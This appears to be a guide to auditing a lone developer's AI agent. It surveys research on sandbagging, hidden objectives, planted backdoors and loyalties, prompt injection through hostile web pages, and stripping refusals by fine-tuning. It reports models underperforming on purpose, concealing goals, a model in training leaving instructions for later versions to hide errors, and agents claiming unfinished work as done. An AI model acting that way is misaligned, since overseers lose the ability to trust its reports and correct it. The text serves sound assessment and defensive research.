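The assessor should repeat the main tests with three sets of notes: an empty set, the developer's own after a month of use (with private details replaced), and a set containing planted falsehoods and hostile instructions. A program can also play the user for 200 sessions in a row, which at six minutes each would take 20 hours and cost $50 in chip time. But each session depends on the ones before it, so a series without failures counts as one trial of a long history, and the rule of three can't be applied as if the sessions were 200 independent trials.

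### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the first full case that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. An AI system accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss jailbreaks or backdoors. They also cannot test the system's parts separately, for example to see what a model would do without the filter in front of it. Their choice of questions can bias the results, and a developer who knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

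A model's explanations are also unreliable, because the reasons it gives for an answer may not be what produced it. Black-box testing can find a fault but gives the developer little help in locating the cause. Most importantly, a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are none.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Her audits examine how a system treated real people, using all the historical data she can get so that she doesn't have to guess at inputs. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out where. In her view, an auditor whom the developer also pays for repairs has a reason to find repairable faults. She also considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and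 doesn't mind how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

O'Neil is right about harms that are common, visible in the outcomes and already on record. Suppose the invented developer had sold the agent to employers, and it had ranked 10,000 job applicants. An assessor could test for discrimination without the weights by comparing how often the agent shortlisted equally qualified men and women. But her method needs the records, which Casper and colleagues would probably count as outside-the-box access. A chat window alone isn't enough for her kind of audit either.

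Her argument is weaker when there is no history to examine, or when the harm is rare or comes from an attacker who has not yet attempted it. All three apply to the invented project, whose only user so far is its developer. Casper and colleagues are also right about systems whose weights will be public. Users can remove the filters, delete the system prompt and retrain the model, and a test of the agent as delivered can't establish what it will do after those changes.

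Even for everyday harms, a passed audit stays valid for only a limited time. O'Neil told a commenter that systems need constant monitoring because "things change in weird ways".

### Systems that keep learning or are not language models

Some lone developers claim to have an AGI that learns continuously or isn't a language model. Many public safety tests are designed for chat models with fixed weights, so the assessor has to check which ones still apply.

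| Test | If the system keeps learning | If it is not a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks with a fixed scoring rule | Works on a saved copy | Works if the system can accept the tasks |
| Harmful requests and jailbreak prompts | Works if it converses, but needs repeating | Does not work; use situations that permit a harmful action |
| Reading the written reasoning | Works if it writes any | Usually impossible |
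| Asking whether it is being tested | Works if it converses | Does not work; compare its conduct in test and real conditions |
| Traps, such as a fake password or forbidden file | Works, but it may learn to avoid them | Works if it can reach them |
| Review of past decisions | Describes earlier versions | Works |
| Emergency stop | Works, but needs repeating | Works |

Testing a system that learns from every exchange can change the system, so the assessor should save a copy, record its hash, and start each trial from that copy. To check the effect of ordinary use, the assessor can let a second copy learn from 200 ordinary sessions, save the result, and repeat the tests, starting each trial from a fresh copy of that result. If the system refused 45 of 50 harmful requests before the sessions and 30 of 50 after them, ordinary use may have weakened its refusals. When a test finds no failures,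 the upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the saved version tested. If the developer can't save and restore the system's state, each trial affects the next, and the rule of three no longer applies because it assumes independent trials.

An assessor of AIGES would need this procedure if its "self-correction" turned out to change the system's code or weights.

A system that isn't a language model may have no way to refuse a request, but it can still take a harmful action. For example, an agent might have learned by trial and error to operate a computer from screenshots. The assessor could build 300 different simulated desktops in which the quickest way to finish a job is to delete somebody else's files, and count how often the agent deletes them. The arithmetic is the same as for a chatbot, but building the desktops would take much longer than writing 300 prompts, and a lone developer's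 budget might cover only a few dozen.

Some systems can't attempt an unfamiliar task until they are trained on examples of it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is one, so an assessor with only black-box access, which does not allow training, could not test it on a new puzzle.

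## Testing with the weights, code and training data

An assessor who has the weights can train a copy of the system. If the system can't attempt a task until it has seen examples, this is the only way to test it. The assessor can also read the model's activations and compare the model with earlier versions. The code and training data can show why the system behaves as it does. In the invented project, the assessor has all of these except the base model's training data, and searches the fine-tuning data through a program instead of reading it.

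### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known comparison of access is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API.

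Four teams are too few to rule out a difference in skill. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. Later experiments help to separate their effects, which matters because a lone developer often has only one of the two.

### Fine-tuning to draw out hidden ability

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by "unlearning", which is further training meant to make the model forget a subject. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as the invented model, and saved eight versions from each method. They also included one model from another group, for a total of 65.

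They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six altering the model's weights or activations. The table shows the share of questions about hazardous biology that three of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
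| Unlearned by ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

In tests that used only prompts, the model in the second row seemed to have lost its knowledge of biology. But Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples to reverse any unlearning method that had left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. One step is too little to teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

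Fine-tuning can also give a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a confidential prompt attack, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. An assessor who can't draw out an ability by fine-tuning therefore has some reason to expect that prompts won't either, but no guarantee, since the confidential attack did better on the other five models. All 65 models came from one Llama model, and others may behave differently.

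Che and colleagues got similar results with nine models whose makers had adjusted how they respond to harmful requests, eight of them to refuse more reliably. All the safety-tuned models were vulnerable to alteration. The assessor of the invented project should therefore expect a short fine-tuning run to remove the model's refusals, and shouldn't count them as a safeguard once anyone can download the weights. It is more useful to assess what the model can do without them. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks of this kind in one toolkit, so a small project doesn't have to write its own.

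### One demonstration against sandbagging

In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the testers did worse than guessing when they could not train the models. Taylor and colleagues then allowed training in a second phase of 80 person-hours. The testers repeatedly trained each suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. A model that is hiding an ability should improve sharply, while a model that lacks it should improve little.

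This exposed Cedar, a sandbagger that had fooled the testers in the first phase, and they raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. Overall, they still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking, so training it on other tasks did not help. The testers ran out of time to try the method on hacking tasks, where it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points.

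Honest models sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on a science exam. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after training on a single winning game, because their opponent always played the same moves and they could copy that game. An assessor should therefore choose a demonstration that doesn't contain the answers to the test.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. For a safety assessment, removing it is often enough. If the invented model writes working attack code after seeing one example, the assessor knows it has that ability and needn't establish why it failed before. The assessor can also train the base model on the same demonstration to see whether the fine-tuned model improves by an unusual amount. The testers in the game couldn't make this comparison because they were forbidden to work out which original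 models they were testing.

Other training methods did worse in the game. Teaching the models to stop refusing did not improve either sandbagger. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes raised a sandbagger's score, but it sometimes did the same when the model was not sandbagging.

### Reading activations

A probe is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the testers built probes for deception by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how its activations differed. The probes gave clearly raised readings on one model, Cedar, across many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, which the opposing team had trained two models to use, and one of those models was honest. The testers could not tell which readings to trust and mostly ignored them, including the correct one.

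*AuditBench* compares a wider range of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

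With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts. The first had the model under test continue plain text outside the chat format, and succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs. The second had it write the user's side of a conversation, and succeeded in 53.2 per cent. The third supplied the first words of the model's answer, and succeeded in 51.6 per cent.

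Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions more directly. With one tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, partly because models then reported faults they did not have and the investigator pursued them.

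The weights are still useful. Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because they don't inspect the model's internals, but many chat services don't let users run raw text completion or write the start of an answer. Someone running the weights on their own machine can always do both.

Examining a model's internals may help only a little, even when the model misleads people about its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict the rest. When explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining the model's internals. When explanations were missing or false,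 the best tools, which trace how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known tools gave no reliable improvement.

The benefit of internal tools can also depend on which behaviour is hidden. In the medical models examined in *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three tools helped an investigator find a planted racial bias, but one made a planted age bias harder to find. Researchers plant nearly all of these behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that works on them will work on faults that arise naturally. For now, a small project should use activations to decide what to test next, because a reading alone isn't enough to condemn or clear a model.

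### Comparing versions of a model

An assessor who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can compare them to look for what fine-tuning changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on the same texts. For every possible next token, it subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's, then combines the differences over many texts and ranks the tokens. If "invoice", "urgent" and "transfer" ranked highest for the invented model, the assessor would want to know why fine-tuning had made it more likely to write about payments.

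A related method recovers whole statements by comparing the two models' output probabilities. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports that it recovered facts that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, as well as a fictional person nobody had meant to include. The AI that generated the training texts had repeatedly included this character, and the fine-tuned model had learned about the character from them. The method needs only output probabilities, so an assessor can use it without the weights or the training data if the owners of both models expose those probabilities.

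Saved versions from different stages of training can show when a behaviour appeared. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared two stages of OLMo 2, an open model whose developer also published its training data. The later version had learned to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, which the earlier version almost never did. Nobody had planted the fault, and ordinary safety tests would probably miss it because they send harmful requests without such added instructions.

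The later stage of training had used 378,341 pairs of answers, each marked to show which one the model should prefer. Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault to particular pairs in three steps:

1. They fed the old and new answers to a prompt through the earlier version of the model and subtracted the average activations for the old answer from those for the new one. Averaging the results over 150 prompts gave the direction in which the model's behaviour had changed.
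2. They did the same for each training pair, subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched.

They then retrained the model after changing 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs. Removing those pairs cut harmful responses by 63 per cent, and reversing which answer was preferred cut them by 78 per cent. Retraining is needed to check that the pairs caused the fault, because a pair can resemble a fault without having caused it. The ranking took 12 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $30, so a lone developer could afford it. But it requires the training data and two versions of the weights. An assessor would also have to adapt it for the invented project, which was fine-tuned on ordinary text instead of pairs.

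### Searching the training data

Some planted behaviours are much easier to find in the training data than in the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held suitably extreme views. The models behaved normally on ordinary requests.

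Unless the tester knew the politician's name, five kinds of prompt test found nothing in any of the trained models, even when the tester knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. With the name, individual tests succeeded at most 17 per cent of the time. Without the name, an automated tool that held whole conversations also could not reliably tell the trained models from ordinary ones.

Lamerton and Roger then gave an AI model 100 random conversations from the training data and, without naming the politician, asked it to rate how worrying each was. They repeated this with three smaller shares of poisoned conversations (those written to plant the loyalty).

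| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations given the highest rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, and the highest rating probably missed roughly half or more of the poisoned conversations. But one clear example is enough to start an investigation, and it would probably give the assessor the name that the prompt tests lacked. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so their experiment compares training data with prompts but not with weights. They point to earlier work in which simple probes detected a different kind of planted behaviour, and suggest that white-box methods might succeed here too.

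A random sample is much less useful when the poisoned material is rare. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters during their first stage of training. If the invented developer's 2 billion tokens consisted of 2 million documents and 250 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 documents would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a poisoned one.

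The assessor can instead have a model read everything. Reading a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so an 8-billion-parameter model could get through the data in about 23 hours, for $58. Checking false alarms would then be the main expense. If the model wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, a person would need 11 hours to check them at 20 seconds each. Grouping similar documents first would help, because the person could dismiss a whole group after reading a few.

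Even with all the training data, it can be hard to find which document a model learned a particular fact from. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on a known set of invented encyclopedia articles and tried to match each answer to its source article. Their best method ranked the right article in its top ten about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best ordinary search. Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. The assessor should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

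A developer who wants to hide something may also be able to make the training data look harmless. Lamerton and Roger cite research on passing traits to a model through apparently harmless text, a technique that might defeat this kind of search entirely.

### When nobody kept the data

Many lone developers delete their training files or lose track of what went into them. The assessor can then recover some of the content from the model, but not a reliable copy of the data.

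The comparison methods described above are the most practical option, since they need only the fine-tuned model and its base. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to find other data that would have a similar training effect, but it needs the training method and the number of steps as well as both sets of weights. The data it finds may show roughly what the model learned, but can't prove that a particular email was in the original files. *WARP* (2026) tries to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text from the weights. Its reported tests include GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, but that doesn't show that it works on a model more than 60 times larger.

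If the invented developer had lost the fine-tuning data, the assessor could still measure how often the model produces what look like real names and telephone numbers, but would have no list to check them against. The simplest solution might be to repeat the fine-tuning, for about $175, on data the developer has kept.

### What each finding required

| Finding | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
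| Unlearned biology knowledge was still in the model (Che and colleagues) | Needed | Not needed |
| Cedar was hiding its ability (Taylor and colleagues) | Needed, in order to train it | Not needed; one new example was enough |
| The model had learned certain planted facts (*Reading the Finetuning Prior*) | Not needed; output probabilities from both versions were enough | Not needed |
| Someone had trained the model to favour a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | Not needed | Needed, unless the tester knew the name |
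| Mislabelled examples had weakened OLMo 2's refusals (Xiao and Aranguri) | Two versions needed | Needed |

The weights are most useful for finding out what a model can do, and the training data for finding out what someone taught it and where a fault came from. An assessor who has to choose should ask for the weights if the main worry is misuse by strangers. The training data may be more useful if the worry is that the developer or a data supplier planted something.

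### Reading the code

Reading the code can sometimes settle questions that no number of tests can. If the function that sends the invented agent's messages accepts any address, the agent can write to strangers, even if it didn't do so in 3,000 trials. If the function refuses every address outside a list of five, the agent can't write to anyone else unless it can edit the list or send messages another way, such as through a contact form on a website.

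A reviewer of the scaffold should therefore trace each tool from the model's request to its effect on the outside world, and look for missing limits as well as mistakes:

- Can the agent repeat a failed step for ever, or spend money without a maximum?
- Does the program put text from a web page into the prompt as if the user had written it?
- Can the agent read the file that holds its own passwords?
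- Does the stop button end the whole program, or only the current conversation?
- Does the code behave differently on a certain date or computer?

A scaffold can make an agent sandbag even if the underlying model doesn't. For example, a single line of code could make the agent more cautious whenever it runs on an unfamiliar machine. The developer might have added the line to make debugging easier, but the assessor would still be testing a more cautious agent than the one people use.

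The training code shows what the developer rewarded, which can explain a strange habit in the model. It doesn't show what the model learned, so the assessor still has to test the model. The same is true of the scaffold code, which limits what the model can do but doesn't determine what it does within those limits. An assessor can establish from the code that the agent is able to email a user's notes to a stranger, but has to run the agent to find out how often it would.

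### Open weights without the developer's help

Once a developer publishes weights, outsiders can do much of this work without asking. The UK institute, a government body, did so for its attacks in the study by Che and colleagues. The researchers altered Meta's published weights as they liked and measured the results without Meta's help.

Outsiders may run tests that the developer skipped. Che and colleagues note that Meta's own pre-release safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include altering the weights, although any user could alter them once the models were released.

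Outsiders usually lack the training data. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of models whose maker had published the later training data, the training software and the intermediate versions. Without these, a government institute can show that a model has a dangerous ability but may be unable to trace the ability's origin. Outsiders also can't see how the developer's server filters or records requests.

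By refusing a thorough assessment before release, the invented developer would only delay it. After the model was published, anyone with an H100 chip and a few hours could remove the model's refusals and report what they found, and by then the developer could not withdraw the model.

### What can stay hidden from everyone

Even full access can't guarantee that an assessor will find everything. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who controls training can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find.

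"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a way to plant a backdoor in any machine-learning model so that testers who can only send inputs and see outputs can't find it. The backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a valid digital signature, and then does whatever the planter chose. To trigger it without the planter's private key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe would take impossibly long. Someone who could read the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

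Their second result removes that hope for certain fairly simple learning methods. A malicious developer can use the agreed training algorithm and data, and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that training requires. Even someone with the architecture, the weights and the training data then can't efficiently tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It doesn't establish that anyone can do the same to a modern language model, but it rules out a general guarantee that full access will reveal every backdoor.

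Preventing a backdoor may be more practical than detecting one. If the assessor chose the random numbers used in training and the developer released the resulting model, the developer could not tamper with the randomness. The invented developer could afford to repeat its fine-tuning this way, but the base model's training would remain unchecked. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three co-authors, cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), also studies how to remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

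The tools for interpreting a model are still crude, so an assessor can have every file and still not understand how the model reaches its answers. This is a more common obstacle than a cryptographic backdoor, which a lone developer is unlikely to plant.

### An architecture that only its developer understands

Some tools for reading activations work with only one model. Zhong and colleagues chose a small Google model for their experiments partly because other researchers had already built tools for it. Taylor and colleagues' testers didn't use sparse autoencoders, which split activations into patterns that people can try to interpret, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers tried ready-made autoencoders on the two models they fit.

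Suppose another developer has spent $50,000 training a new architecture from scratch. No ready-made probe or autoencoder will fit it. The assessor can still read the code, search the data and compare the behaviour of saved versions. The assessor should also be able to fine-tune the system, because the developer's program must already be able to train it. For anything further, the assessor has to rely on the developer to explain the design, because no one else understands it.

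The developer's explanation may be sincere but wrong. For example, the advertised two-module design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model turned out to contribute little. The assessor can test the developer's understanding by asking for predictions. Before seeing any results, the developer writes down whether each of 20 changes, such as switching off a module, will raise a score, lower it or leave it about the same. Someone guessing at random would get about seven right, and would get 15 or more right less than once in 5,000 attempts. A developer who gets at least 15 right therefore understands something real about the system, but one who gets only eight right probably can't explain why it is safe.

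Assessors should test each claimed safety component separately. If the developer says that an "ethics module" blocks harmful plans, the assessor can make the same harmful requests with and without it. If the system refuses just as many without the module, the module isn't causing the refusals.

The assessor should also test any new tool on a known fault. A volunteer could secretly choose a harmless quirk, such as recommending an imaginary brand of tea, and have the developer train it into a copy of the system. If the tool can't find the quirk, its failure to find anything worse means very little. This test requires extra training and several days, which a lone developer's budget may not cover. Without it, the report would have to say that the assessor had studied the system's behaviour but could not interpret its internals.

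### Two weeks on the invented project

The plan below covers ten working days. It moves $200 from the $4,900 budget for people to the budget for chip time, which leaves enough to pay the specialist for 47 hours. The plan uses 59 hours of chip time, which cost $147.50, and the remaining $52.50 would pay for 21 more hours if runs fail. The volunteer does the black-box comparison separately, using the original $100 of chip time.

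| Days | Work | Specialist | Chip | A result that would change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Check the search program and run it over all 2 billion training tokens | 8 hours | 23 hours | Private emails or planted instructions: remove them and train again |
| 3–4 | Read the scaffold code and trace every tool | 12 hours | None | No limit on recipients, spending or repeated steps: add limits before testing the agent |
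| 5 | Attack the weak points in 40 runs with hostile web pages | 6 hours | 4 hours | A page makes the agent send out its notes: no release until the developer repairs this and someone retests it |
| 6–7 | Fine-tune copies of both models to draw out hidden abilities | 8 hours | 12 hours | The fine-tuned model is clearly more dangerous than the base model: don't publish the weights |
| 8 | Compare output probabilities with the base model and any saved versions | 5 hours | 6 hours | The model favours a subject that the training data doesn't explain: write new tests about it |
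| 9 | Train probes and read activations | 4 hours | 6 hours | A strong reading: run more tests, but draw no conclusion from it alone |
| 10 | Repeat surprising results from fresh copies | 4 hours | 8 hours | A result doesn't recur: report it as unconfirmed |

The data and code come first because a problem in either would lead the developer to change the system. If the private emails were found on day nine, retraining would cost only $175, but the specialist would have to repeat 17 hours of tests on the new weights, for $1,700. Repairing the scaffold would cost less because the specialist would have to repeat only the tests of the agent, not those of the model alone. The search should run on a machine the developer rents, to keep the emails private.

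On days six and seven, the specialist briefly fine-tunes both models to remove their refusals, then trains separate copies of both on one correct demonstration of each kind of task, which should expose sandbagging. Full training of an 8-billion-parameter model needs more memory than one H100 has, so the specialist would train a small set of added weights instead. Each 16-step run would take a few minutes at most, and most of the 12 chip-hours would go to testing the resulting models.

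Suppose that afterwards the base model completes 30 out of 100 tasks that involve attacking computers, and the fine-tuned model completes 32. Publishing the weights would then give criminals little that they can't already download. Suppose instead that the fine-tuned model completes 45. Two equally able models would show a gap that wide by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so the specialist should repeat the comparison with new tasks. If the gap remains, the developer should keep the weights private and look for the cause in the training data.

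If the specialist falls behind, they should first drop the activation work planned for day nine, because it is the least likely to change a decision. They should drop the code review only as a last resort, because no earlier assessment can have covered the agent's tools.

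## Judging the developer, wording the finding and keeping it valid

After two weeks of tests, the specialist knows a lot about one copy of the invented system. But the developer can rewrite its prompts that evening, and may have another version on a second computer. So anyone who wants to rely on the result also needs to know how the developer works, exactly what the result covers and when it stops applying.

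### Four ways a sound test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance (who decides what, and how) together, because harm depends on how these interact. An auditor who examines only one part can describe it accurately and still mislead readers about the overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds, all of which can occur in a one-person company.

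**Unseen versions.** Laboratories keep many versions of a model, and an auditor may see only the most visible or best behaved. The invented developer might have a dozen saved versions, including one that no longer refuses anything and runs at the developer's home with access to a real email account. A clean result for the release version would be accurate but wouldn't cover that one. The assessor should list every version the developer admits to having and state which one the tests covered.

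**Changed configuration.** The same weights can behave differently after someone changes the system prompt, a filter or a tool. Companies often have a review process that records such changes, but a developer working alone can make one and forget it. Suppose the developer deletes the instruction to ask before sending a message. The report no longer describes the agent in use. The hash of the weights stays the same, so someone would have to check the hash of the prompts to detect the change.

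**Safe parts combined unsafely.** The invented agent's memory, web search and messaging might each pass a test alone. Together, they could let an attacker use a web page to make the agent look up its notes and send them to a stranger. But testing the whole agent is harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. An assessor therefore needs more runs to test the whole agent than the model alone.

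**Weak internal security.** A company may protect its public service well but leave its weights or training machines exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. The invented project's website could have a strong login while the developer keeps the key that signs its updates on an everyday laptop. An assessor who attacked only the website would miss this easier way to reach every user.

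A lone developer with one project comes close to Brundage and colleagues' exception for companies that do little besides develop the audited system, so an assessor can conclude more about the whole project from a limited audit. But that mainly addresses the problem of unseen systems, and the assessor largely has to take the developer's word that there are none. The other three errors can occur in a project with a single system.

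### What one person lacks

A lone developer has no colleagues for the assessor to interview. Run logs can replace some of the evidence colleagues would have given, but the developer controls the logs.

A one-person project also has no separation of duties, the practice of dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The hypothetical developer writes, tests, approves and publishes each change. Even an honest developer may read their own code twice and miss the same mistake both times.

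When a developer works alone, nobody else inside the project can argue for a delay or report a danger that the developer conceals. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers to guard against concealment, but these require another insider who knows something. Two of their other suggestions still work with a single developer. The assessor can pick log entries at random, and can compare public statements with private documents. For example, the developer might promise on the website that the agent always asks before sending a message, but describe six occasions in private notes when it didn't.

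If the developer falls ill or loses interest, there may be nobody who can repair a fault or warn users. An agent on a rented server could keep sending messages until the payment card expires.

None of this is evidence that the developer has behaved badly, and the report should make that clear. It should also list which of these checks were missing, because readers used to company audits may assume they took place.

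### Home-built aircraft

In the United States, people can legally fly an aeroplane they built in a garage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify it as experimental if amateurs built most of it for their own education or recreation. Builders usually prove this with a log and dated photographs. Before the first flight, an FAA inspector or an authorised private inspector reads the records and examines the aircraft. The inspector doesn't certify that the design meets the standards for factory-built aircraft, and a notice on board warns passengers that the aircraft doesn't have to meet them.

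The aircraft must then stay in an assigned test area away from crowded places and carry no passengers. Test flying traditionally lasts 25 or 40 hours, depending on the engine and propeller. Afterwards, the builder records that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. The aircraft needs an inspection every year and more test flights after a major change.

A single AI developer could copy much of this without waiting for a law. A log kept during the work is more credible than one written for the assessor. The invented agent could spend its first 40 hours with dummy accounts and simulated websites, and return to them after every major change.

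The comparison fails in three important ways. Thousands of people can download the same faulty agent, so it can cause harm in many places at once, while an aeroplane can crash in only one. Aircraft inspectors can draw on a century of accidents, but there is no agreed list of defects to look for in an agent. And the builder of an aeroplane often flies it in tests, which is a powerful reason to find its faults, whereas an AI developer may lose nothing when an agent reveals a stranger's notes.

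### TrueCrypt

TrueCrypt was a free program for encrypting files and disks, written by anonymous developers. In 2013, the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security specialist Kenneth White began raising money from the public for an audit. In April 2014, the security firm iSEC Partners reported 11 flaws in the start-up code and Windows driver of version 7.1a, but no sign of a deliberate backdoor.

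On 28 May 2014, before the cryptographic part of the audit, TrueCrypt's website announced that development had ended and warned that the program might contain unfixed security problems. The organisers finished the audit anyway. In 2015, the security firm NCC Group reported several more flaws, some serious, and again found no sign of a backdoor. The original developers had stopped maintaining the program, so users who wanted fixes had to turn to successors such as VeraCrypt, which other programmers had built from the same code. Later that year, a Google researcher disclosed two more flaws in the Windows driver that iSEC had already examined.

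The audit outlasted the developers because the source code was public, donors paid for the work and the auditors had a fixed version to examine. An assessor who depends on a lone developer's server would have to stop if the server went offline. The invented project's assessor should therefore agree in advance that, if the developer disappears, they will keep the tested files and publish whatever the tests have established.

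Other programmers could read TrueCrypt's code and continue the work. They could also fine-tune an abandoned model, but they could not tell from its weights why it behaves as it does. TrueCrypt also ran only on its users' own computers, so its developers could abandon it without leaving an agent running on a server.

### Substitutes for colleagues

A lone developer can replace some of the missing checks. Other fields use the measures below, but they are still proposals for a one-person AGI project, because no trial of them in one seems to have been published.

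| Missing check | Possible substitute | Where people already use something similar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can object | A second person with authority to stop any run or release | Many software projects require a second person to approve changes | The developer can run another copy elsewhere |
| Separate duties | Updates that need signatures from two people out of three | Some systems for distributing software | All three may be friends |
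| Independent records | A log of releases kept by someone else | Public logs of the certificates that identify websites | It contains only what the developer submits |
| Approval of spending and permissions | Limits that only the second person can raise | Company payment cards and cloud accounts | The developer can open another account |
| Someone to take over | Sealed instructions, and a server that stops unless somebody renews it | Train controls that apply the brakes if the driver stops responding | Stopping a system doesn't repair it |

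The second person doesn't need to understand machine learning. In the invented project, a former colleague could hold the administrator password for the server, cap spending at $50 a week and keep the list of addresses the agent may write to. They could be told to stop the agent if it contacts any other address, or if the developer can't be reached for 24 hours. They should also occasionally stop a harmless run without warning. If the developer restarts it at once from another account, the second person has no real power to stop the agent.

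Choosing the wrong person can be worse than having nobody. Xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, had depended largely on one maintainer for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan became a trusted second maintainer and hid a backdoor in two releases in 2024. The invented developer should choose someone whose identity other people can confirm, and give that person the power to stop the agent but not to alter it.

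### Testing before the final version

Most assessors test a system shortly before release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids obvious misbehavior while its developers are watching and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version may lack one of these protections and reveal its intentions. Further training may then hide the problem without removing it, in which case a test of the final version alone would miss it.

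There is some evidence that observing training can reveal worrying behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. This doesn't establish that tests of the finished model would have missed the behaviour. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild, so it isn't clear how to test for one correctly.

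Apollo proposes three kinds of check: testing saved versions from partway through training, inspecting the training data, and reviewing the developer's decisions. For that review, the developer records each problem noticed during training and the response to it. Suppose the invented agent sometimes claims to have finished tasks that it hasn't. The developer adds 500 examples of honest-sounding reports, and the complaints stop. The agent may have learned to be honest or only to sound honest. An assessor who knows about the change can compare the agent's reports with its actual work, but one who sees only the final version may not think to do so.

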